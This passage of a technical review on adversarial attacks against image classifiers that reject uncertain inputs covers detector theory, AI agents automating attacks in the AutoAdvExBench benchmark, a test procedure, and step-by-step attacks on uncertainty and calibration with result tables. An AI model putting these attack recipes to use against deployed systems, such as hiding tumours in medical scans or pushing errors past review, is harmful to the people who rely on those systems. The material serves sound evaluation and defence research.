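The classifier in the proof is too slow to run in practice. At a distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine settings, so the classifier would have to search up to about 10²⁹³¹ images. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast, reliable detector, even if no fast, reliable classifier exists.

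Tramèr doubts that this gap is of much use at present, because robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but this robustness doesn't carry over to new images. The classifier in the proof uses no more training data than the detector did, only more computation at prediction time, and nobody knows how to turn that computation into robustness. This argument rests on what researchers currently know, though, and they have shown that robust classification does require enormous computation for some artificial problems. A failed check is therefore a strong reason to attack a detector harder, but refuting the detector still requires a successful attack.

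The factor of two also leaves room for a rejection rule to help. A system that can reject inputs could in principle be as reliable at 8/255 as a classifier without rejection is at 4/255, where robust accuracy is much higher. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees, which no attack can overturn, support this. In Tramèr's comparison, a detector with such guarantees reached 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a classifier with such guarantees reached 39% at 4/255.

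The theorem does not cover two kinds of attack. The first uses a sticker or patch, whose size is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers. The proof needs a distance for which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε, and this measure lacks that property. The second aims to get correct predictions rejected, which the definition of robustness does not count as a failure because it lets a detector reject every altered input without penalty.

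### Automating adaptive attacks

A good adaptive attack takes an expert days or weeks, which is one reason so many papers lack one. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how much of this work AI agents can do. It gives an agent the code of a defence and 1,000 images. In its main result, a defence counts as broken if accuracy falls below half of its value on clean images. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a teaching course, rewritten to be easy to read.

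The agents worked in four stages: getting the defence running, making it differentiable so that gradients could flow through it, trying a one-step attack, and extending that attack to many steps. In the first round of tests, the agent that did best on real code completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never fixed the problem. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of one software library. In a later round in 2025, a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching versions.

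Agents have improved a lot since, so these rates are probably too low for today's models. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the first round. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents discovered attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 published methods, and proposes that surviving such an automated search should be the minimum for any new defence. That minimum seems reasonable, but an agent may fail because of an old library rather than a strong defence, so a failed automated attack should not replace a human one.

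### A test procedure

The steps below combine advice from Carlini and Wagner with advice from Feng and colleagues. The quickest tests come first, because a defence that fails one of them needs no further testing.

1. Fix the perturbation budget and the rejection threshold before attacking. Carlini and Wagner suggest a threshold that rejects 1% of clean inputs. Use at least one dataset harder than MNIST.
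2. Attack the classifier alone with a strong multi-step attack, and count how many wrong predictions the rule accepts. Include images with random noise of the same size as a control.
3. Make the whole system differentiable, including the detector. Where a component such as JPEG compression has no useful gradient, use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
4. If the system uses randomness, keep it switched on, fix the normalisation layers, and attack the average prediction over several runs.
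5. Attack the classifier and the detector together. Try more than one loss, as well as a two-stage attack that first changes the label and then lowers the uncertainty. Check that the terms of the loss are of similar size.
6. Add attacks that don't depend on the system's gradients, such as images built on a separately trained copy and the random search in AutoAttack.
7. For each input, keep the most damaging result from all the attacks. Report selective risk and coverage at the chosen threshold.
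8. Raise the budget until the defence fails, and compare the claimed robustness with the best classifier at half the budget.

Ready-made attack software saves work in most of these steps, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying on it without validation, especially for safety-critical systems. For example, the second softmax in the Bayesian studies came from an attack library that was correct for ordinary networks, which output raw scores, but wrong for networks that output probabilities.

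A faulty test usually leaves visible signs:

- **More steps make the attack weaker.** The faulty Bayesian tests reported 96.0% accuracy for HMC under a one-step attack and 97.0% under 40 steps of PGD. After correction, the figures were 11.6% and 2.2%, in the order one would expect.
- **Many gradients are exactly zero.** The attack then has no direction to follow, and the images stay close to where they started.
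- **An attacker with less access does better.** If images built on a copy fool the system more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is at fault.
- **A huge budget does not break the defence.** An attacker who can turn every picture grey must be able to reduce accuracy to chance, unless the system rejects the grey pictures.
- **The controls look wrong.** In Smith and Gal's experiment, the detector accepted noisy images more readily than clean ones, which pointed to the error in how the code had made them.

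Outsiders need the code to check most of this. The errors Feng and colleagues found were in papers whose code was public. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and had to rebuild seven of them from the written descriptions.

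## Protecting the uncertainty estimate from attack

An uncertainty attack can defeat a rejection rule without changing any predictions. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish overconfidence attacks, which lower the uncertainty estimate so that existing mistakes are accepted, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it and overwhelm reviewers with correct predictions. One of their examples is a system that counts people in a crowd from surveillance video. Bad weather should make the system uncertain, but if an attacker suppresses that uncertainty, the police may trust a count that is far too low.

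In the earlier example of ten ranked predictions, seven right and three wrong, the selective risk at 70% coverage was 14.3%. If an attacker reorders the predictions so that the three wrong ones are the most confident, the risk rises to 42.9%. The model is still right seven times out of ten, so an operator who monitors only overall accuracy will not notice the attack.

### Reversing the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack that does this to real models. It treats each image as follows:

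1. Compute how the model's confidence in its predicted label responds to a tiny change in each colour value.
2. If the prediction is right, move every value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every value in the direction that raises it.
3. If the predicted label changes, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If nothing works, leave the image alone.

They tested it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows selective risk averaged over all coverage levels when the attacker has full access to the model.

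| System | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 |
| EfficientNet-B0, trained partly on adversarial examples | 0.073 | 0.145 | 0.570 |

The ordinary EfficientNet-B0 gets 22.3% of the images wrong. The worst possible order of its predictions would give an average of 0.558, so the attack at 0.005 reversed the ranking almost completely. Nearly all of the model's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

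These changes are smaller than those most attacks on the label need, because the attacker doesn't have to push an image across the decision boundary. But some are too small to be practical. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one colour step, so saving the image would erase it. That column describes an attacker who can feed numbers directly to the model. Larger changes, averaging five to seven steps, also work. Galil and El-Yaniv used them to raise the average risk to between 3.5 and 6.5 times its normal value when they built the altered images on ten other networks and used the target only to look up its predicted labels.

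For this attack, the attacker needs to know which predictions are right. An attacker without the true labels can use a second accurate model as a guide, or choose an attack that doesn't depend on which predictions are right. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender can raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

### Ensembles, dropout and trained rejection

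More elaborate uncertainty estimates are also vulnerable. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a network trained to select which CIFAR-10 images to reject. With ε = 0.005, the attack raised the error rate among accepted predictions from 0.67% to 8.29% at 77.8% coverage. They also attacked an epistemic estimate, the variance over ten dropout runs, and raised the average selective risk of one ImageNet model from 0.120 to 0.624. Epistemic estimates have therefore been tested a little more than Ledda and colleagues suggested in 2024.

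The most damaging attack on the dropout variance targeted the ordinary confidence of a single run with dropout switched off, which raised the risk to 0.624. Attacking the variance itself raised the risk only to 0.453. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that targeting the ordinary confidence lets the attacker control the distance to the decision boundary more directly. Carlini and Wagner's attack against dropout likewise succeeded only after they removed the uncertainty estimate from the loss.

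In 2023, Ledda and colleagues compared three attacks that lower a model's uncertainty estimate on CIFAR-10, using 150 steps of PGD with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The first minimises the variance directly. The second pushes all the sampled networks towards the most likely wrong class, as Carlini and Wagner did. The third pushes them towards whichever class is already most likely, and was the most effective overall. Pushing towards a wrong class takes longer because the uncertainty rises as the image approaches the decision boundary and falls only after the label has changed.

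The two teams disagree about ensembles. Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resistant than single networks, while Ledda and colleagues found them the least resistant of the methods they tested. At 8/255, the variance of a five-network ensemble fell to about 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for dropout. But Galil and El-Yaniv measured how badly the ranking of right and wrong predictions suffered, which can't be inferred from a very low variance alone. The budgets also differ. In the table above, the ensemble has a clear advantage at 0.0005 and hardly any at 0.005, and 8/255 is about six times 0.005. An ensemble probably does make a very small attack harder, but it's a poor defence against an attacker with the usual budget.

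Ledda and colleagues then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images of classes the networks had never seen, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. As the attack budget grew, the systems began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. They also attacked segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. Such models are normally uncertain along the edges of objects, and an attack that minimised the variance hardly changed that. An attack that pushed every pixel towards "background" removed both the object and the uncertainty across the whole picture. On a medical scan, this would remove a tumour from the map without any warning.

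### Attacks on calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. For predictions grouped by confidence, it is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four attacks that do not change the model's predicted labels. The attacks used random search and needed no access to the model's gradients. The results below are for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

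| Attack | What it does to the confidence | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.6% | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | Lowers it everywhere | 46.5% | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | Raises it everywhere | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it on right predictions, raises it on wrong ones | 50.2% | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | Moves it to a random target | 51.4% | 0.558 |

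Calibration error is a poor measure of the damage when an attacker wants errors accepted. The overconfidence attack produces only a small calibration error here because the model is usually right. A model that is right 88% of the time and assigns 100% confidence to every prediction has a calibration error of 0.12, yet a rejection rule with a 95% confidence threshold would accept nearly every mistake.

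Starting from predictions with 90% confidence, the attack needed 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence by at least 10 points and 36.5 to raise it to about 99%. This difference may not mean that flooding reviewers is easier than slipping errors past them, because the increase in confidence was a larger change in odds. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds of the predicted class by 11, while going down to the 77.9% that the attack reached divides them by only about 2.5.

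Detectors built for ordinary attacks are less reliable against attacks on calibration. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.998 for ordinary random-search attacks to 0.894 for maximum-miscalibration attacks. Another common detector fell from 0.901 to 0.545, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On traffic signs, some detectors still worked well against the gradient-based versions of the calibration attacks.

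Attacks can also make the confidence of text models less reliable. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied the confidence that language models state in words and found that attacks increased GPT-4's calibration error in most cases.

### The uncertainty span

Can adversarial training, which targets wrong labels, also protect the uncertainty estimate? Testing it against one uncertainty attack would leave the others open, so in their 2024 paper Ledda and colleagues measured the whole range an attacker can reach. The uncertainty span of an input is the highest predictive entropy the attacker can produce within the perturbation budget, minus the lowest:

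span(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of H(p(x + δ)) − min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of H(p(x + δ))

If an attacker can move the entropy of an image anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, the span is 0.6. Every attack described above that targets entropy is limited to such a range. With a rejection threshold of 1.0, the system accepts this image whatever the attacker does, but with a threshold of 0.7, the attacker can choose whether the system accepts or rejects it.

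### Why adversarial training makes a model underconfident

Ledda and colleagues explain the effect for two classes, A and B. Suppose that inputs looking exactly like x belong to A with probability z and to B with probability 1 − z, and that the model gives A the probability α. Ordinary training minimises

−z log α − (1 − z) log(1 − α)

The minimum is at α = z, so with unlimited data the model would be perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by β, whichever class that is. The loss becomes

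−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the model's probability for A, α, falls from 0.90 to 0.82, and its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.471. α falls because, at 0.90, the attacker could lower the probability of B from 0.10 to zero in the one case in ten where B is correct, and the loss would be infinite. At α = 0.82, B still has a probability of 0.08 under attack.

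Underconfidence should make both uncertainty attacks harder. An attacker who wants to reach a certain low entropy has further to go. At the other end, entropy with two classes is highest at the decision boundary, and a robust model keeps more inputs away from the boundary. In the example, suppose the attacker can move the probability by 0.1 in either direction:

| Model | Probability of A, no attack | Range under attack | Entropy range | Span |
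|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.279 to 0.593 | 0.314 |

The span shrinks even though the attacker is equally strong in both rows, because entropy changes more slowly as the probabilities approach an even split. A model that always predicts 50:50 has a span of zero but is useless, so a small span is good only if the model still distinguishes doubtful inputs from clear ones.

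Part of the argument fails with more than two classes. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.28 and each of the others 0.08. The prediction is right and far from a tie, yet the entropy is 2.175, close to the maximum of 2.303. An attacker can therefore raise uncertainty a great deal without coming close to changing the label, and robust accuracy sets no firm limit on that increase. The derivation also holds β fixed while the model learns, although adversarial training is meant to weaken the attacker. Ledda and colleagues present the theory as a guide rather than a final account.

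### Spans of 23 robust models

They then measured the spans of 15 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and eight ImageNet models at 4/255, all from RobustBench. For each dataset they attacked 8,000 images with 150 steps of PGD, once to raise the entropy and once to lower it. The highest possible entropy is ln 10 = 2.303 for CIFAR-10 and ln 1000 = 6.908 for ImageNet. In the table, the calibration gap is accuracy minus confidence, so a positive gap means the model is underconfident.

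| Model | Mean span | Share of maximum entropy | Gap, no attack | Gap, uncertainty raised | Gap, uncertainty lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smallest reliable span | 0.335 | 15% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, highest robust accuracy | 0.368 | 16% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, largest span | 0.920 | 40% | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, smallest span | 1.348 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
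| ImageNet, largest span | 2.272 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Without an attack, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and seven of the eight ImageNet models were underconfident, as the theory predicts. After the attack that lowers uncertainty, only five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models had become overconfident.

One CIFAR-10 model had a mean span of only 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable. The model's architecture is based on differential equations and tends to obscure the gradients that PGD follows, so the attack may not have found the real extremes.

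The model with the smallest reliable span classifies 85.7% of unaltered images correctly, but its average confidence is only about 47%. Its good score is at least partly due to low confidence on nearly every image. Robust accuracy is also only a loose guide to the span, since two models with robust accuracies of 63.35% and 63.89% had spans of 0.470 and 0.920.

The shares of the maximum in the table understate the remaining danger. In four of the CIFAR-10 models, including the one with the highest robust accuracy, the entropies of unaltered images were spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1.8. A span of 0.37 is about 30% of that range, so an attacker could move a typical image past nearly a third of the others in the ranking, easily enough to get it across a nearby threshold.

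The comparison also includes no undefended model, so it ranks robust models without measuring how much of the reduction is due to adversarial training. Galil and El-Yaniv did compare versions of EfficientNet-B0 with and without adversarial training, and concluded that it gave no significant protection. In their results, however, it lowered the average risk from 0.292 to 0.145 at the smaller attack budget, though the benefit was gone at a budget of 0.005. Their model is also a weak test, because its training method uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images rather than to resist attacks.

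### Attacks on unfamiliar images

Ledda and colleagues also tested whether entropy could still pick out images of unfamiliar classes after an attacker had lowered it. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes, and attacked only the CIFAR-100 images. At a budget of 8/255, the AUROC for five of the six robust models fell from 0.816–0.836 to 0.642–0.676, a serious loss but still better than guessing. Undefended models had failed completely in the team's earlier work.

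The attack lowered the sixth model's AUROC from 0.840 to 0.348, so attacked unfamiliar images usually received lower uncertainty estimates than ordinary familiar ones. Before the attack, this model had the best score of the six. It also had the largest span of the CIFAR-10 models, but its robust accuracy of 63.89% was ordinary. Neither its clean score nor its robust accuracy would have revealed this weakness to someone choosing a model.

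The attack did much less harm when handwritten digits replaced the unfamiliar classes, and the same model's score fell only from 0.943 to 0.914. But three of the six models scored below 0.67 on digits even without an attack. Entropy measures uncertainty between the known classes, and it may be low even for an image that resembles none of them.

### Calibration of adversarially trained models

Other studies agree that adversarial training lowers confidence but disagree about whether this improves calibration. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models with ordinary models of the same architectures. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the average calibration error was 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. Under PGD attack, the averages were 0.27 and 0.68.

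The 0.67 figure can't be the usual calibration error. An overconfident model that gets 95% of images right can be off by at most 0.05, because its confidence cannot exceed 100%. Grabinski and colleagues' formula has an adjustable exponent, and a high exponent puts nearly all the weight on the worst-calibrated group, which may explain the numbers. These numbers are not comparable with those of Obadinma and colleagues. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, since the robust models were also consistently less confident in their wrong predictions. But robust and ordinary models were about equally good at ranking their errors on unaltered images.

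In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) studied 326 ImageNet models and found that calibration error tended to rise with adversarial training. Croce and colleagues found that most models trained against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value were clearly underconfident. Models trained against attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the change could be better calibrated than ordinary models, but recalibrating both kinds of model removed this advantage.

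These findings are more consistent than they seem, because adversarial training lowers confidence, which first corrects an overconfident model and then makes it underconfident. Calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, so whether it rises or falls depends on how overconfident the model was to begin with and how far its confidence dropped. In a rejection rule, however, overconfidence lets errors through, while underconfidence causes needless rejections. In the two-class example, a prediction with a true error rate of 10% appears to have one of 18%, so a rule that rejects above 15% would wrongly reject it.

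Temperature rescaling can correct much of this. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities, and a T below 1 raises confidence. In the example, a T of about 0.69 raises the 0.82 back to 0.90. Croce and colleagues found that rescaling considerably reduced the calibration gap between robust and ordinary models but did not close it.

But rescaling also changes the uncertainty span, which rises from 0.314 to 0.376 in the example. With two classes, rescaling never changes the order of the predictions, so a rule whose threshold moves with the scale accepts and rejects the same inputs as before, whether or not they have been attacked. Part of the apparent protection therefore came only from the change in scale. The same applies when defenders set the threshold from clean data. If the model is less confident everywhere, the threshold shifts too, and the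 attacker no longer has to move the uncertainty further to cross it.

### Training and correcting the estimate

Obadinma and colleagues compared several defences against their maximum-miscalibration attack. These are the results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature rescaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
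| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Adversarial training helped but lowered accuracy by nine points. It helped more on traffic signs, where the calibration error after the attack was 0.160, compared with 0.419 for an undefended network. Surprisingly, training on the calibration attacks themselves gave less protection, possibly because those examples never cross the decision boundary and so are less useful for training. The attack hardly affected two of three stronger robust models from RobustBench, whose errors rose from 0.190 to 0.209 and from 0.185 to 0.214. Obadinma and colleagues still consider such models unsuitable where calibration matters, because they were badly calibrated before the attack. That seems too harsh if most of the initial error is underconfidence,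 which rescaling can reduce.

Compression scaling has the best result in the table, but it does little to improve a rejection rule. It maps low confidence values into a narrow high range, on the assumption that an accurate model is usually right. This lowers the calibration error but appears to leave the predictions in roughly the same order of confidence. If an attacker has given wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, the wrong answers will probably still rank higher after scaling.

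Some newer methods train the model's confidence directly. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. Attacks made CLIP less accurate but lowered its entropy on most of 16 datasets, and adversarial training with an added term for the total amount of evidence largely corrected this. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes that expose underconfidence and added the resulting images to ordinary adversarial training. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that a model tends to be poorly calibrated on inputs that are easy to attack, and trained it to be less certain about those inputs. This is more selective than lowering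 confidence everywhere, so it should cause fewer needless rejections.

Tests of any such method have to account for the scale of the model's scores. Croce and Hein made an attack on one very confident model far more effective by dividing its scores by a constant. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later showed that an underconfident model can also look more robust than it is, and that testers have to search for the right temperature to expose this. Since adversarially trained models tend to be underconfident, a defender should try several temperatures when attacking the uncertainty estimate. The defender should also run the attack in both directions, lowering the uncertainty on wrong predictions to measure selective risk under attack and raising it on correct ones to measure the remaining coverage.

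## Training for robustness and rejection together

Ordinary adversarial training pairs every attacked image with its correct label, and the defender adds a rejection rule afterwards. A defender who knows that the system can reject inputs can instead train the model to be unsure about attacked images, so that the rule rejects them.

If an attacker alters a picture of a cat by 8/255, a model trained for robustness should ideally still output 0.90 for cat. A model trained for rejection should output about 0.10 for each of ten classes, so that the system rejects the picture. Rejection is easier to learn because the model doesn't have to find the right class for every alteration up to that size. It may also carry over better to larger alterations, since "unsure" remains a sensible output however much the image changes, while "cat" eventually becomes wrong. But anyone who can alter inputs can then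 get them rejected, so training for rejection suits systems where a wrong answer is much worse than a review.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, pursue the second aim. Their method works like this:

1. Split each training batch in half, and leave one half unaltered with its correct labels.
2. For each image in the other half, search within the budget for the change that gives the highest probability to any wrong class.
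3. Replace the correct label of that image with a target that becomes more uniform as the change grows.
4. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on both halves.
5. After training, set a confidence threshold that rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

The attack in step 2 differs from the usual one, which lowers the probability of the correct class. With ten classes, the usual attack might reach an output of 0.10 for everything, which a rejection rule would catch. An attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted needs one wrong class to have a high probability, so the training attack searches for

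max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ)

The target in step 3 depends on the size of the change. With K classes, it is

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖ / ε))^ρ

target = λ × correct label + (1 − λ) × uniform distribution

The exponent ρ sets how fast the target approaches a uniform distribution as the change to the input grows, and Stutz and colleagues use 10. For a change of one tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. With ten classes, the correct class gets a target probability of 0.349 + 0.651/10 = 0.414, and every other class gets 0.065.

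| Change, as a share of the budget | λ | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The fall is deliberately steep so that the output should be almost flat by the time the change reaches the edge of the budget, and nothing in training encourages confidence to rise again further out. But the steepness also affects changes that nobody would normally call an attack. The training budget for colour images was 0.03, and a change of a single colour step, about 0.004, already lowers the target for the correct class to 0.32. On SVHN, the set of house numbers, the rejection threshold was about 0.6, so a model that matched its targets would reject an image after a worst-case change of one colour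 step.

Stutz and colleagues also describe a case where their method avoids the usual loss of accuracy. Two inputs lie exactly ε apart and have different labels, and 30% of the data are at the first input. An attacker can turn either input into the other, so ordinary adversarial training trains the model towards both labels at both points. The model can then do no better than always predicting the more common label, which is wrong 30% of the time. With the fading target, the attacked copies favour neither class, so the clean examples decide the label at each point and the error is zero. But the confidence at the rarer input is only 65%, so a strict threshold might still reject it.

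### Results on seen and unseen attacks

For each distance, Stutz and colleagues ran up to seven attacks with as many as 50 restarts, and kept the most damaging result for each image. Most of the attacks maximised confidence in a wrong class, so they were adapted to the rejection rule. The table shows the error rate among images for which the system accepts at least one version within the budget. Both models use a threshold that rejects 1% of correct predictions on clean images. Training used only the attack in the second row.

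| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | SVHN, ordinary adversarial training | SVHN, confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Maximum change of 0.03 (seen) | 59.9% | 68.4% | 48.3% | 39.1% |
| Maximum change of 0.06 | 90.3% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 53.1% |
| Euclidean distance of 2 | 98.3% | 52.2% | 99.5% | 29.0% |
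| Sum of all changes of 24 | 98.0% | 58.8% | 99.8% | 31.7% |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 79.6% | 66.1% | 26.0% | 3.7% |

The method clearly helped on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack used in training, and no better at twice that budget. It did better against the other kinds of attack and on clean images, but attacks at a Euclidean distance of 2 still caused errors on about half of the images. On CIFAR-10, a ready-made TRADES model had an error rate of only 43.5% against the attack used in training, although it had about ten times as many weights.

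The calibrated model's most impressive result was rejecting every image that an attacker made by starting with random noise and adjusting it to raise the model's confidence. The ordinary adversarially trained model accepted 72.5% of such images on CIFAR-10. This supports the idea that a uniform output carries over to inputs far from the training data.

The measured error rate depended heavily on the number of attack restarts, especially for the calibrated model. On SVHN, the best single attack run against that model gave an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each example across all 84 runs gave 39.1%. For a model adversarially trained on half-clean batches, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take this as a sign that their model is harder to break. It also suggests that the 84 runs probably missed some errors, since additional runs kept finding new ones.

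Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tested the system with a stronger set of attacks. They measured the share of images that it classifies correctly when unaltered and either classifies correctly or rejects under attack. On CIFAR-10, this share fell from 43.7% under the original kind of attack to 27.7% under the stronger set at a budget of 8/255, and from 38.2% to 8.8% at 16/255. The method was meant mainly to protect against larger changes, and the stronger attacks removed almost all of that protection.

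Chen and colleagues also showed that an attacker can cause rejections with very small changes, which could be used to overwhelm the reviewers. At a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, the calibrated model was robust on 75.5% of images by the same measure and rejected only 1.82% of clean ones. Yet changes of at most 0.02 were enough to get 99.3% of the images rejected. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 grey steps, so it would not be lost when the file is saved.

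### Prior Networks

A Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, like the evidential networks described earlier, but its training includes examples on which it should be unsure. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier of this kind on two groups of images. The target was a distribution concentrated on the correct class for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and a flat distribution, which makes every set of class probabilities equally likely, for unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 and, in one version, also from a one-step attack run during training with random perturbation budgets. The loss is the sum of two KL divergences, one for each group.

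Because the network never has to classify the attacked images, it loses little accuracy on clean ones. Its error rate on clean images was 8.2%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network. Standard adversarial training usually raises that rate by several percentage points.

Malinin and Gales count an attack as successful only if it changes the label and also evades detection. They set the threshold where this joint success rate equals the share of clean images rejected. Multi-step attacks that were not designed to evade the detector had joint success rates above 90% against an ordinary network and against dropout sampling. Against the Prior Network trained on one-step attacks, the rate peaked at 15%. This is a large improvement, but at that peak the system also rejects 15% of clean images, which is too many for most services.

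Their informed attacker tries to change the predicted class without changing the uncertainty. If the network's parameters for three classes are (90, 6, 4), the attacker searches for an image that gives (6, 90, 4). This only reorders the numbers, so every uncertainty measure computed from them stays the same. The attack reached the chosen class on nearly all images with an ordinary network, on 45% with a Prior Network and on 40% with the version trained on attacks. The AUROC for detection fell by only about 10 points.

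Malinin and Gales go too far in concluding that attacks are not a great security concern if the uncertainty measure is appropriate. They tried one kind of informed attack with at most 100 steps, and it needed many more steps to succeed against Prior Networks than against the ordinary network. The attack also tried to match an entire distribution, which is stricter than necessary because an attacker only has to get below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout failed because of a poor choice of loss, and the same may have happened here. Malinin and Gales call for tests with stronger attacks.

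### A reject class and learned rejection scores

A network can also have a separate output for "reject". Laidlaw and Feizi proposed a method of this kind in 2019, which learns the classifier and the region to reject at the same time. A simple loss for an attacked image would be

−log( p_correct + p_reject )

With outputs of 0.3 for cat, 0.6 for reject and 0.1 for dog, this loss is 0.11, compared with 1.20 if only "cat" counted as right. Clean images keep the ordinary loss, which stops the network from rejecting everything. The training attack has to lower the probabilities of the correct class and the reject class at once, so the network is trained against an attacker who knows about the reject class. This matters because Carlini and Wagner easily evaded a detector that used an extra class. In 2021 Sheikholeslami and others adapted the idea to training methods with guarantees.

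A third approach learns a rejection score alongside the classifier. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) starts from the probability that the model gives to the correct class, which it calls true confidence. True confidence equals ordinary confidence when the prediction is right, but if a prediction with confidence above one half is wrong, true confidence must be below one half because the probabilities add up to 1. For predictions with confidence above one half, true confidence would therefore separate right from wrong perfectly. The correct class of a new input is unknown, so during adversarial training the method also trains an extra part of the network to estimate true confidence. In practice, how well the method separates right from wrong depends on how accurate this estimate is under attack.

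The same work criticises confidence-calibrated training for controlling the probability of the correct class, while the rejection rule uses the highest probability of any class. The two differ on a misclassified image, and the highest probability may not follow the training target. The later successful attacks on the method fit this criticism.

### Comparing joint training with a simple threshold

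Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary adversarial training plus a confidence threshold, using attacks adapted to each defence. In their measure, the attacker can cause either a wrong answer on an image, with a penalty of 1, or a rejection, with a penalty that depends on how much the image was changed. The penalty is 1 for rejecting a clean image and may be zero for rejecting a strongly altered one.

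The table shows the share of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on which the attacker succeeds, so lower is better. The middle column also counts a rejection as a success if the change to the image is no larger than a tenth of the budget. All thresholds reject about 5% of correct predictions on clean images.

| Method | 8/255, rejecting altered images is free | 8/255, rejecting tiny changes is an error | 16/255, rejecting altered images is free |
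|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training and a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% | 89.5% |
| TRADES and a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 72.3% | 100.0% | 91.2% |
| Classify-or-detect training (Sheikholeslami and others) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 90.5% |
| Learned true confidence | 51.2% | 51.3% | 88.7% |
| TRADES and a consistency check | 42.9% | 42.9% | 78.1% |

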